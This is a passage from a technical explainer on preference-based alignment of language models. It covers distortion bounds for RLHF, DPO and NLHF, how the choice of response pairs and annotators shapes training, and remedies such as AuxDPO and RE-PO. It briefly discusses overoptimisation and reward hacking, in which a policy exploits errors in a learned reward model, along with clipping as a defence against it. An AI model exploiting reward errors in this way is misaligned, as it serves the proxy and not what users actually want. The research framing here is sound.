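which is close to b/2 when b is large. Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below this value when each user contributes one comparison and there are many possible responses. If users give several comparisons, the same floor applies to methods that rarely choose a response that loses to every other one, including RLHF. More elaborate methods might do better by using the connections between one person's answers.

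A small minority with strong preferences produces the floor. Suppose b = 4.6, so a user picks a response with utility 1 over one with utility 0 in 99% of comparisons. One response has utility 1 for 1% of users and 0 for everyone else. Each of the other responses has utility 0 for that 1% and 0.0043 for the remaining 99%. Votes on every pair then split evenly, so no method can identify the special response from the votes. Its average utility is 0.01, while each of the others averages 0.0043, so a method that picks one of the others gets a lower average utility by a factor of 2.34.

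### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2024, reaches this floor. It trains a model to predict which of two responses people would prefer, instead of giving each response a single reward. The model's predictions define a game in which two players each choose a policy, and a player scores when its policy's response beats the other's. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by switching policies. The equilibrium policy wins at least half the time, on average, against any other policy within the KL limit.

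That property makes the guarantee easy to prove. NLHF's policy wins at least half of its contests against the policy with the highest average utility, so its win rate minus 1/2 is at least zero. By the upper bound above, U(NLHF)/4 − ℓU(best) must also be at least zero. Therefore, U(best)/U(NLHF) is at most 1/(4ℓ), which is the floor.

At b = 4.6, NLHF therefore guarantees a distortion of at most about 2.34, so users get at least 43% of the best achievable average utility. The table compares this guarantee with the upper bound that Gölz and colleagues prove for RLHF without a KL limit.

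| Sharpness b | Vote for utility 1 over utility 0 | Floor, which NLHF reaches | Upper bound for RLHF without a KL limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Without a KL limit, RLHF's worst-case distortion grows at least in proportion to b and at most with the square of b. DPO has the same distortion in this analysis because it has the same optimum.

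NLHF's guarantee holds for any sampling distribution that covers every pair. In the three-response example, NLHF without a KL limit always picks the second response, at both noise temperatures, because that response wins both of its pairwise comparisons. But NLHF doesn't always maximise average utility. In the summary example at b = 1, it picks the medium length, as DPO does, and average utility is a quarter below the achievable maximum.

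In practice, NLHF also depends on accurate predictions for pairs that annotators never saw. Developers can't solve the game exactly over all possible texts, so they approximate the equilibrium by training the policy against versions of itself.

### Exponential losses under RLHF and DPO

Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of RLHF and DPO can grow exponentially with b under a KL limit. Their construction uses three responses, which I will call niche, mediocre and popular. The numbers below are for this construction with b = 10.

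| | Utility for 0.02% of users | Utility for everyone else | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niche | 1 | 0 | 0.0002 |
| Mediocre | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Popular | 0 | 1 | 0.9998 |

Suppose the popular response appears in the data 25,000 times as often as either the niche or the mediocre response. Almost every comparison involving one of those two is then against the popular response, which the niche response beats 0.0245% of the time and the mediocre response beats 0.0223% of the time. The niche response therefore gets a higher Borda count and a higher reward than the mediocre one, even though the mediocre response would beat it 73% of the time in a direct contest.

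This matters because the policy cannot switch to the popular response, which has by far the highest reward. The reference policy almost never produces that response, and produces each of the other two about half the time. The KL limit of log 2, or 0.69, allows the policy to put nearly all its probability on one of those two, but not to make the popular response common. RLHF therefore moves to the niche response, whose average utility is one five-hundredth of the mediocre one's. NLHF's guarantee at this sharpness is a factor of 5.

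The loss occurs only if the data consists mostly of responses that the reference policy hardly ever writes. This could happen when developers train a weak model on comparisons between a much stronger model's responses. Gölz and colleagues show that RLHF's distortion can have no upper limit, even for a fixed b, if the two responses in a pair are not sampled independently.

### What changes when the data match the reference policy

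Gölz and colleagues left open how badly RLHF can do when the sampling distribution equals the reference policy. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026) address this case for RLHF with clipped rewards and attribute the exponential loss to the mismatch between the two distributions. In what they call a representative regime of the KL penalty, distortion grows in proportion to bB, up to logarithmic factors, where B is an upper bound on the log-ratio of a response's probabilities under the two distributions. When the distributions match, distortion is at most proportional to b, the best possible growth rate.

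Clipping replaces any reward beyond a chosen limit with that limit. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) describes it as an existing defence against policies that exploit errors in the reward model. It can also reduce the loss of utility in the example above. The niche and mediocre responses both score more than 8 below the popular one, so a floor set 5 below the popular response's score would give them equal rewards. The policy would then keep producing each about half the time, and users would get half of the best achievable average utility instead of one five-hundredth.

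However, the limit has to match the annotators' sharpness. With b fixed at 1 in the reward model, sharper annotators produce larger fitted rewards, so the same limit clips more responses and erases more of the differences between their rewards. The theorem also doesn't automatically apply to ordinary DPO, which has no reward scores to clip.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* summarizes the loss under mismatch as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. But for long texts, B can be large even when two models write similarly. If a 500-token response is 10% more likely per token under the model that wrote it than under the reference policy, its log-ratio is about 48. Grouping responses by meaning would make the calculated mismatch much smaller, but ordinary training assigns probabilities to exact texts.

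Matching the distributions limits the worst loss but does not ensure that DPO chooses the response with the highest average reward. In the three-response example, the reference policy and μ can both be uniform, and at b = 1 DPO still favours the first response, which provides 90% of the best average reward. Dividing the rewards by 9 puts them between 0 and 1 and raises b to 9, where the upper bound for RLHF without a KL limit is about 20. That bound guarantees users only about 5% of the best average, far less than the 90% they get.

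Typical losses could be much smaller than the bounds, because each bound is for the worst-case population that satisfies the assumptions. Gölz and colleagues also analyse one prompt at a time, with enough comparisons of every pair and a policy that can take any form. Real training has few labels per prompt and may stop early, which could make results better or worse than in theory. To find the typical loss, researchers would need to measure how strongly real users feel about different responses, which the pairwise votes in most preference datasets don't show.

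## Choosing whose responses the annotators compare

The choice of pairs can change what training favours even when all annotators agree. A dataset covers only a tiny share of the responses a model could write, and a network can't represent every possible policy. The developer's choice of whose responses to compare therefore affects both what the model can learn from the labels and which value of β is safe.

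### The options and what they cost

- An existing dataset is the cheapest source. UltraFeedback, for example, offers four responses to each prompt, so a developer needs at most new labels.
- Other models, usually stronger ones, can write the responses. Llama-8B-Instruct wrote those in the Magpie-Air dataset.
- The starting model can write them. This requires generation and labelling, and the pairs are on-policy only until training changes the model.
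- The model can write fresh responses throughout training, which keeps the data on-policy but requires repeated generation and labelling.
- A mixture adds some of the model's own responses to an existing dataset.

Papers name these options inconsistently. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) calls the starting model's responses "off-policy" and an existing dataset "offline". *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls the model's own responses "on-policy", which is the usage here.

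Developers often collect fresh responses in rounds. Meta trained its Llama 3 models with several rounds of DPO at β = 0.1, as Matrenok and colleagues describe, and each round began by sampling from the latest model and making it the new reference policy. Each round applies the odds rule again to the new reference, so T rounds at β have the same optimum as one round at β/T. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula with the same property for a simplified model whose responses are single numbers. Five rounds at β = 0.1 can therefore move the policy as far as one round at 0.02. A comparison between one round on old data and five on fresh data changes both the age of the data and how far the policy can move.

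### What comparisons leave undetermined

Fitting a Bradley-Terry model recovers the difference in reward between two responses only if a chain of comparisons connects them. If annotators only compare A with B and C with D, the labels don't show whether A is better than C.

Like the IPO loss, the DPO loss fixes the ratios between the probabilities of compared responses but not their total probability. Kim and colleagues prove that this total can fall, for example from 90% to 1%, without changing the loss, no matter which other responses gain the lost probability. In RLHF, such a shift would change the objective, because the KL penalty applies to everything the policy generates.

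In practice, the effect on the other responses depends on the network. When Kim and colleagues took one training step on a single pair, the preferred response became more likely, the rejected one became less likely, and most other responses barely changed. But a response similar in meaning to the preferred one also became noticeably more likely. When they took a step on many pairs together, many preferred responses became less likely, which they attribute partly to such similarities between responses.

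The fit also estimates the rewards of rare responses poorly. Suppose annotators make 1,000 comparisons with a common alternative, and one response appears in only 10 of them, with votes close to even. The standard error of its log-odds of being preferred is about 0.63. If the fit overstates the log-odds by that amount, the optimum makes the response's odds 3.5 times too high at β = 0.5 and about 560 times too high at β = 0.1. If the response had appeared in all 1,000 comparisons, an error of one standard error would make its odds only 1.9 times too high at β = 0.1.

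A smaller coefficient therefore lets the policy move further toward responses that the preference data barely cover. Errors in the fitted rewards don't average out, because training makes responses with overestimated rewards more likely and the others less likely.

### Overoptimisation and coverage

Researchers call this problem overoptimisation. The policy keeps improving by the learned reward while getting worse by the true one. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimised policies against these. As the policies moved away from their starting point, the large model's scores for them rose and then fell.

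In 2024, several papers examined the problem for methods that train on fixed comparisons. Tang and colleagues found that methods that keep sampling from the model being trained (on-policy sampling) outperformed methods that don't. Tajwar and colleagues also generally favoured on-policy sampling.

Song and colleagues gave a condition for when fixed data is enough. Their global coverage condition requires a constant C such that

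π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ≤ C

for every response and every policy that training could produce. The condition holds if the reference policy gives every response a probability of at least 1/C. With three equally likely responses, C is 3. For a language model, C is astronomically large, since almost any particular 500-token text has a minute probability. Song and colleagues argued that DPO needs this condition to reach the best policy. (Poor coverage can also multiply the utility lost to disagreement, as the distortion bounds showed.)

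Later work has shown that coverage alone isn't enough. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example in which DPO makes the model worse even with perfect coverage, unlimited data and annotators who share one reward.

### How lopsided pair counts reverse a preference

The DPO derivation assumes that the policy can be any distribution. Gopalan and colleagues study what happens when it can't. For any policy, the quantity β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] acts as an implied reward, and a network with limited flexibility can produce only some combinations of implied rewards. They prove that DPO picks the combination that minimises

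Σ n_ij · KL(p_ij ‖ q_ij)

where the sum runs over pairs of responses, n_ij is the number of comparisons between responses i and j, p_ij is the true vote share and q_ij is the share that the implied rewards predict. If some combination fits every vote share, the sum can reach zero and the counts don't matter. Otherwise, DPO fits the most frequently compared pairs best.

Their example has three responses with rewards of 2, 3 and 1, so the second is the best. The reference policy makes all three equally likely, and b is 1. The policy has one adjustable number, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so making the first response more likely always makes the second less likely.

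The implied rewards are βθ, −βθ and 0, apart from a shared constant, and each pair calls for a different value of βθ.

| Pair | True difference in reward | βθ that fits this pair |
|---|---|---|
| First minus third | 1 | 1 |
| First minus second | −1 | −0.5 |
| Second minus third | 2 | −2 |

Two of the three pairs push θ towards negative values, which favour the best response. But if annotators mostly compare the first response with the third, that pair outweighs the other two and θ becomes positive. Gopalan and colleagues calculated the result for two sets of counts. Their calculation subtracts 1 from each reward, so the table adds it back. The results match β = 1.

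| Comparisons (first–second, second–third, first–third) | Method | θ | Probabilities of the three responses | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Reference policy | 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 2.00 |
| 5, 5, 50 | DPO | 0.40 | 47%, 21%, 32% | 1.90 |
| 5, 5, 50 | IPO | 0.10 | 37%, 30%, 33% | 1.97 |
| 10, 10, 10 | DPO | −0.43 | 21%, 48%, 31% | 2.17 |
| 10, 10, 10 | IPO | −0.10 | 30%, 37%, 33% | 2.03 |

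With the lopsided comparison counts, DPO makes the best response the least likely and lowers the average reward below where it started. More labels in the same proportions would not help. The reversal begins when annotators compare the first and third responses about 3.6 times as often as each of the other pairs.

Changing the coefficient β can't correct the direction, because the data determine the product βθ. Lowering β to 0.1 makes θ ten times larger, and the best response then has a probability of 0.03% under the lopsided counts and 99% under the equal ones.

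RLHF with an accurate reward model would not lower the average reward here. The KL penalty is zero for the starting policy, so any policy with a lower average reward scores worse than the starting policy on the RLHF objective.

Real networks have billions of adjustable numbers, so conflicts this stark should be rarer. Still, a dataset can easily contain many comparisons between mediocre and bad responses and few that involve excellent ones. If the network tells mediocre responses from bad ones by a feature that the mediocre ones share and excellent ones lack, training could push the policy away from excellent responses.

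### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues propose a remedy, AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable offset δ(y) to each response's implied reward during training. The offsets absorb the parts of the true reward that the policy can't express, so they no longer distort θ. Without a restriction, they could absorb everything and leave the policy nothing to learn. They must therefore satisfy

Σ π_ref(y) · δ(y) · ∇log π_ref(y) = 0

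where ∇log π_ref(y) is the direction in which the network's weights must move to make y more likely. The condition means that the offsets, treated as rewards, would give RLHF no reason to move the policy away from its starting point.

In the example, the condition requires the first two responses to have the same offset. The true rewards 2, 3 and 1 then split into implied rewards of −0.5, 0.5 and 0 plus offsets of 2.5, 2.5 and 1. This fits all three pairs exactly, so AuxDPO gives the same result for both sets of counts, with θ = −0.5 and an average reward of 2.20.

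The theory relies on an approximation that is accurate only when the policy stays close to the reference. Computing the RLHF optimum directly for a KL coefficient of 1 gives θ ≈ −1 and an average reward of 2.42. AuxDPO moves only half the distance to this optimum.

For language models, Gopalan and colleagues give each training pair two offsets and enforce the condition approximately within each batch. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. DPOP is a variant of DPO that penalises lowering the preferred response's probability.

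| Training data | Before training | DPO | IPO | DPOP | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 25.4% | 27.1% | 31.7% | 32.6% | 39.3% |
| Other MMLU-Pro questions | 25.4% | 46.6% | 47.2% | 48.3% | 52.0% |

Another experiment measured how often three models gave the better response a higher probability than the worse one. AuxDPO beat DPO in all 12 combinations of model, test and training data, though IPO beat both in one. AuxDPO's advantage was larger when training could change only a small part of the network, which fits the idea that limited flexibility causes the problem.

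The explanation is less convincing for full-size training. A batch contains far fewer responses than the network has weights, so its gradients will usually be linearly independent. The condition then holds exactly only when every offset is zero, which makes AuxDPO the same as ordinary DPO. The researchers add a term that keeps the offsets away from zero, so the gains may come partly from that term or from the looser fit it allows. AuxDPO also reserved about three times as much memory as DPO on most of their processors.

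### When a model's own responses are the worse choice

On-policy responses, which the model generates itself, suit a strong starting model better than a weak one. Sun and colleagues trained three models for two rounds of DPO, using either UltraFeedback responses or on-policy responses in each round. The same automatic judge, PairRM, labelled all the pairs. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

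| First round | Second round | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Dataset | None | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| Own | None | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Dataset | Dataset | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Dataset | Own | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| Own | Dataset | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| Own | Own | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

Llama, which had already been through preference training, always gained more from its own responses. Phi-2 always did better with the dataset, though some differences were tiny. Zephyr, which had only supervised training, reached 33.3% when trained on the dataset and then on its own responses, compared with 22.2% in the reverse order.

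The model's own responses differ from the dataset's in quality and variety as well as in origin. To separate these differences, Sun and colleagues trained Zephyr on a third set of responses, written by Llama-3-8B-Instruct. These were off-policy for Zephyr, and better but less varied than UltraFeedback's. In the first round, Zephyr gained 12.7 points from UltraFeedback, 5.4 from Llama's responses and 5.6 from its own. In a second round, after a first round on UltraFeedback, it gained 3.0 points from UltraFeedback, 8.6 from Llama's responses and 12.5 from its own.

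They conclude that a model first needs varied responses, to learn roughly what people prefer, and later needs good ones. Being on-policy wasn't the main factor in the first round, since Llama's responses and Zephyr's own gave almost the same gain. But the results don't fully separate variety from quality, because Llama's responses differed from UltraFeedback's in both. In the second round, Zephyr's own responses beat Llama's by 4 points, so which model wrote the responses may still matter once the model being trained is reasonably good.

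Sun and colleagues also offer a test for choosing between the two sources before training. For each prompt, a judge compares two of the model's responses with two from the dataset, which gives four comparisons. If the dataset wins more often, the developer should train on it. Otherwise, the developer should use the model's own responses. Before training, the model's share of wins was 62% for Llama, 40% for Zephyr and 23% for Phi-2. (The paper's printed formula gives the dataset's share, but its results make sense only as the model's.)

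With two further models included, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B, the test correctly identified the better source in 14 of 15 cases. The exception was Zephyr after a round of training on its own responses. It won 58% of comparisons but still gained more from the dataset. Many of the correct predictions were for weak models whose results with the two sources differed by less than two points, and for untrained Pythia both sources lowered the win rate. With a different loss, SLiC-HF, the test favored own responses for a Llama model that had trained on the dataset, but the model's win rate then fell from about 29% to 13%.

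### Better preferred responses matter more than worse rejected ones

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, varied the preferred and rejected responses in each pair separately. They used a reward model to rank five responses to each prompt, then trained an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model that had previously received only supervised training. Before this training, the model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 12.7%.

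On UltraFeedback prompts, when the rejected response was always the worst one, raising the preferred response from second-worst to best increased the win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the preferred response was always the best one, changing the rejected response from worst to second-best lowered the win rate only from 36.5% to 33.6%. Widening the gap by changing only the rejected responses produced a gain of 0.8 to 1.4 points. A 2024 study by Khaki and colleagues found similar results whether developers paired the best response with the worst or with a random one.

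A formula from the same paper helps explain why. If the preferred responses come from a distribution π_w and the rejected ones independently from π_l, DPO's optimum is proportional to

π_ref(y) · [π_w(y) / π_l(y)]^(1/β)

A response that is rare among the preferred ones gets little probability for a wide range of rejected distributions, so the exact choice of bad responses often matters little. (Independence is reasonable if one model writes all the preferred responses and another writes all the rejected ones. It is a poor assumption if annotators sort two draws from the same source.)

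At β = 1, with rejected responses from the reference policy, the optimum is π_w. At smaller β, the optimum exaggerates the differences between π_w and the reference policy. Suppose a strong model writes the preferred responses and uses a stock phrase in 20% of them, while the starting model writes the rejected responses and uses it in 10%, and the two models are otherwise identical. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy uses the phrase 99.7% of the time. This can happen even if annotators don't like the phrase, because it helps identify which model wrote each response.

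Fresh rejected responses prevent this. As the policy uses the phrase more often, the phrase also appears in more of the rejected responses, which weakens the pressure to use it. In the same example, training settles at about 19%. Pan and colleagues prove more generally that, at small β, DPO with fixed preferred responses and fresh rejected ones is close to supervised training on the preferred responses with a light KL penalty. In their experiments with UltraFeedback, this kind of DPO had a win rate of 37.6%, against 35.8% for supervised training. With prompts from another dataset, Open Assistant 2, the figures were 19.0% and 18.7%.

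Even a small share of on-policy responses can help if the other data is good. With high-quality preferred responses, making 10% of the data on-policy raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4%, and making 20% on-policy raised it to 39.2%. With low-quality preferred responses, the same shares raised it from 25.8% to 27.7% and 27.4%. But scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell by about two points in the high-quality runs.

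A model can also supply its own preferred responses if a reward model selects them. Kim and colleagues replaced UltraFeedback's preferred responses with the best of several samples from the starting model. The resulting policy won 52.7% of comparisons with one trained on the original pairs. After a second round with samples from the improved policy, the win rate was 58.6%. The second round also added training from a new reference policy, so better responses may not explain the whole gain.

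### How the coefficient affects the choice

Matrenok and colleagues compared sources of responses across two starting models and two datasets, training 225 models for each of four methods. The model started either as it was or after supervised training on the preferred responses. It then trained on the dataset's responses, on the best and worst of six responses it had written, or on a random pair of its own. Combining the two starting points with the three sources gave six data settings.

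The best source of responses depended mainly on the quality of the dataset. With Magpie-Air, most methods did best on the dataset's responses, which came from a stronger model. With UltraFeedback, most did best on the starting models' own responses, which were better than the dataset's. The difference in quality showed in supervised training, which raised one starting model's AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 18.1% to 23.0% with Magpie-Air and lowered it to 9.8% with UltraFeedback.

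The KL coefficient λ also mattered, at least for their own method, QRPO, which trains on single responses and replaces each reward with a quantile, the share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher. On Magpie-Air, the model's own responses worked better at λ = 0.1, while the dataset's responses worked better at λ = 0.003 and gave the best result overall.

This seems to contradict the advice to keep data close to the model when the coefficient is small. A likely explanation is that the data needs to cover the kind of responses the policy will give after training, which may be far from those it gives at the start. Matrenok and colleagues note that QRPO's optimum is roughly what a developer would get by sampling N responses from the reference policy and keeping the best, with N = 1/λ + 1. That is the best of 11 at λ = 0.1 and the best of 334 at λ = 0.003. If the developer draws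 six responses per prompt from that policy, the chance that at least one is in the top 1 in 11 is 44%, but the chance for the top 1 in 334 is only 2%. A stronger model can supply responses at that level.

Matrenok and colleagues warn that training with such a small coefficient on distant data suits narrow tasks but would be unstable in large training pipelines. The result also may not apply to DPO, which uses only the ranking of two responses and can learn superficial differences between their sources.

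### Where the findings conflict

At first, Zephyr improved far more from UltraFeedback than from its own responses, while Matrenok and colleagues mostly got better results without UltraFeedback's responses. The strength of the starting models could explain the difference. Zephyr began at 8.1% on AlpacaEval 2, and the two models in the other study began at 18.1% and 27.2%, so UltraFeedback's responses could be better than Zephyr's but worse than those of the stronger models.

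The findings on quality are harder to reconcile. Pan and colleagues found that better preferred responses helped most, yet Zephyr gained less than half as much from Llama's better responses as from UltraFeedback's more varied ones. Llama wrote both responses in each pair, so they may have been too alike to teach Zephyr much. Pan and colleagues drew on several sources, so their responses were probably more varied. An experiment that changed quality and variety independently, for both weak and strong starting models, could settle the question.

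All of these experiments rely on automatic judges, and most of the results above come from AlpacaEval 2. They provide little evidence about whether human annotators would reward the same choices.

### Choosing a source

The evidence supports the following rules, with more confidence in the first than in the others.

1. Compare the model's responses with the available ones before training. A few hundred prompts are enough to detect a clear difference, since with 400 prompts the standard error of the win share is at most 2.5 percentage points. The same judge should label every pair, because a change of annotators has effects of its own.

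2. If the available responses clearly win, start with them, and favour a varied set for a weak model. Repeat the comparison after each round, and switch to the model's own responses once they win. If the result is close to even, a small training run with each source is more reliable than the comparison.

3. If the model's own responses win from the start, sample several for each prompt and use a good judge to choose the preferred one. The choice of rejected response matters less, as long as the two differ enough for the label to mean something.

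4. If a stronger model writes all the preferred responses, generate fresh rejected ones during training or keep β fairly large. With fixed pairs and a small β, check whether the policy is exaggerating the stronger model's habits.

5. Use a small coefficient only if the data includes responses as good as the ones the policy should end up writing. When they are scarce, a larger β with several rounds of fresh responses is safer. Each round that resets the reference policy adds to the total movement, so measure KL divergence from the original model as well as from the latest reference.

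6. Count how often each kind of comparison appears. If most pairs set mediocre responses against bad ones, add comparisons that involve the best responses, or give those pairs more weight. More pairs in the same proportions will not correct a reversal like the one in the three-response example.

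## Allowing for a change in who the annotators are

Even if a developer compares the right responses, the annotators' judgements may be the wrong ones to train on. Changing the annotators causes a pure scale error only if it multiplies the log-odds of the votes on every pair by the same number. Changing β can correct that error. If the new group has different rewards, training favours different responses, and β only controls how far the policy moves toward them.

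| How the annotators differ from the users | Sharpness b | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Same tastes, more or less care | Changes | Same |
| Some labels chosen at random | Falls, mostly on clear-cut pairs | Same |
| Another population | May change | Change |
| AI judges in place of people | May change | May change |
| A bias toward a feature such as length | Same | Change |
| A different reading of the instructions | May change | Change |
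| Wrong beliefs about what the model can do | Same | Change |

Only the first row is a pure scale error. The labels alone don't show a change of population. For example, contractors' votes can fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly even if contractors like formal answers and users like casual ones.

AI judges can differ from people in both the scale of their preferences and what they prefer. One of the two reward models that Xu and Kankanhalli compared was near-certain far more often than the other on the same pairs, which suggests a difference in scale. An AI judge may also, for example, favor long answers more than people do.

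### When training recovers what an annotator wants

Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, worked out when preference training recovers an annotator's tastes. They describe those tastes as an implicit preference distribution p*, which gives more probability to responses the annotator likes. Shown two responses, the annotator picks A with probability

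p*(A) / [p*(A) + p*(B)]

This is the Luce choice rule, which is the Bradley-Terry model with b = 1 and a reward of log p*. If annotators follow it and the comparisons cover every pair, an ordinary reward model learns log p* up to a constant.

A second theorem covers other choice rules. Suppose the annotator picks A with probability σ(Ω(A) − Ω(B)), where

Ω(y) = f(y) · log p*(y) + g(y), with f(y) > 0

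If training assumes the same f and g for the policy, the optimal policy is p* itself. DPO assumes f = β and g = −β log π_ref, so it recovers p* only if annotators judge responses relative to how likely the reference policy was to write them. If they follow the Luce rule instead, the optimum is proportional to

π_ref(y) · p*(y)^(1/β)

This is the odds rule in different notation. At β = 0.1, it raises the annotator's preferences to the tenth power.

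A wrong sharpness is the mildest mismatch between the two rules, because it changes f by a constant factor and does not change the order of p*. A factor that varies between responses, such as length, can reverse preferences, because long texts have much lower probabilities than short ones. Dumoulin and colleagues trained a language model only on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens and used it as a simulated annotator. Under the Luce rule, it preferred sentences of up to 20 tokens to those of 30 or more 97% of the time. When they divided each log-probability by the sentence's length, the figure fell to 5%.

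A group can also break the rule when every member follows it. To show this, the researchers added a second simulated annotator, trained on sentences of up to 20 tokens. A third model, trained on all sentences under 50 tokens, served as the starting policy and wrote 32,768 pairs. They labelled the pairs in two ways, both with the length-adjusted rule:

- For each pair, one of the two annotators, picked at random, chose the winner.
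- A single annotator, whose p* was the average of the other two, judged every pair.

With the single annotator's labels, the policy learned to write both short and long sentences. With the mixed labels, it wrote medium-length sentences much more often than either annotator model did. Some of these may come from the starting policy, which had also trained on medium-length sentences. But both runs started from the same policy and combined the same two tastes in equal parts, so the difference between them comes from how the votes combine. Strong votes in opposite directions cancel, and a model that assumes one annotator represents the result as indifference.

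In a simpler simulation, the researchers separated two annotators without knowing who gave each label. The same approach failed on the sentences.

### Labels with no preference behind them

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a careless annotator as someone who sometimes flips a coin. If a share p of careful annotators would prefer one response, and a share c of labels are coin flips, the recorded share preferring it is (1 − c)p + c/2. With c = 20%, a 60% vote becomes 58% and a 99% vote becomes 89%. The log-odds fall by a fifth for the first vote and by more than half for the second, so no single value of b describes both changes. The ranking does not change if annotators are equally careless on every pair, because every Borda count then shrinks toward one half by the same proportion.

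The researchers recommend checking whether annotators are consistent with their own earlier answers rather than with an expert's, since an honest annotator may have different tastes. An annotator who picks between two responses at random will repeat an earlier answer only half the time.

People can also answer attentively without having a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, a position paper, apply findings from survey research to preference data. In a 1964 study, Converse found that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. The paper calls such answers non-attitudes and distinguishes them from three other kinds of label:

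- constructed preferences, which people assemble on the spot from whatever seems relevant
- measurement artifacts, which come from the wording or layout of the task
- genuine preferences, which stay stable over time and across wordings.

A non-attitude is a sharpness of zero on that pair, unless the guesses lean one way. Constructed preferences and artifacts can also lean one way, for example toward whichever response appears first, and then they act like a change in rewards. Repeating the question can't catch every problem. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both can be perfectly consistent while rewarding different things.

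Ghafouri and colleagues tested for inconsistency in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. They also report that the inconsistency is biased in particular directions, which changing β can't correct.

These reversals don't show which verdicts were right. Removing annotators at random would also overturn some close majorities, and people who answer inconsistently may hold different values from the rest. The paper accepts that annotators probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better.

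### Wrong beliefs about the model

An annotator may judge a response by what they expect the model to do next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver but worse for a clumsy one. An annotator who overestimates how well the car drives will recommend the cliff road, and training on that recommendation will teach the car to take it even though it drives too badly for that road.

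In their model, the log-odds of a preference equal an inverse temperature times the difference in advantage. Advantage measures how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour, and the annotator calculates it for an imagined agent. A wrong belief about that agent therefore changes the reward but not the inverse temperature.

The paper also proves that if the annotator misjudges the value of one action by δ, the trained policy loses at most δ/(1 − γ) in expected return, where γ is the weight on each future step relative to the one before. With γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 10δ. The proof assumes noiseless labels and a policy that can make a separate choice in every situation and follows every label.

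Dandekar and colleagues then simulated an agent that had to cross a small grid without falling off a cliff. The agent made random moves at a fixed rate, and the annotator assumed a rate that could be wrong. The table gives average returns; higher is better.

| Rate the annotator assumed | True rate 0 | True rate 0.1 | True rate 0.3 | True rate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
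| 0.1 | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 0.5 | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

The correct belief gave the best result in three of the four columns, but assuming that the agent was flawless gave the best or close to the best result in all four. Underestimating a capable agent hurt results far more than overestimating a clumsy one.

A study tested whether people's beliefs affect their labels. Participants watched a simulated car drive well, watched it crash, or watched no video, and then compared pairs of driving clips. After removing people who failed attention checks, the researchers analysed 46 in each group and kept only the answers given with the highest confidence. Those who had seen the crash chose cautious driving more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), though the effect was small. Neither group differed significantly from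 people who had seen no video.

The researchers recommend showing annotators representative samples of the current model's behaviour before they judge. For language models, this probably matters most when a response is one step of a longer task, because annotators have less to imagine when they judge a finished answer.

### Weighting labels by reliability

Several remedies change the loss to allow for unreliable annotators. RE-PO, which Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, introduced, assumes that every pair has one correct label and that annotator k records it with probability η_k, whatever the pair. (Coin flips on a fifth of labels give η = 0.9, because half the flips land on the correct answer.) Training alternates between two steps. With p = σ(βΔ) as the policy's current probability for the recorded label, the first step estimates the chance that the label is correct:

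w = p·η_k / [p·η_k + (1 − p)(1 − η_k)]

The second step updates the policy with the loss

−w log p − (1 − w) log(1 − p)

and moves η_k toward the average w of that annotator's labels.

With η = 0.9, a label that the policy gives a 1% chance gets w = 0.08, so it pulls on the policy about a thirteenth as strongly as it would in DPO. The paper describes the loss as reversing direction on such labels, but w is greater than p whenever η is above one half, so the label still weakly pulls the policy toward it.

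The reversal happens when η falls below one half, which creates a risk for minorities. An annotator who consistently disagrees with the majority looks unreliable, so RE-PO may count that person's votes for the opposite side. A bias that everyone shares is also a problem, because it leaves every annotator looking reliable.

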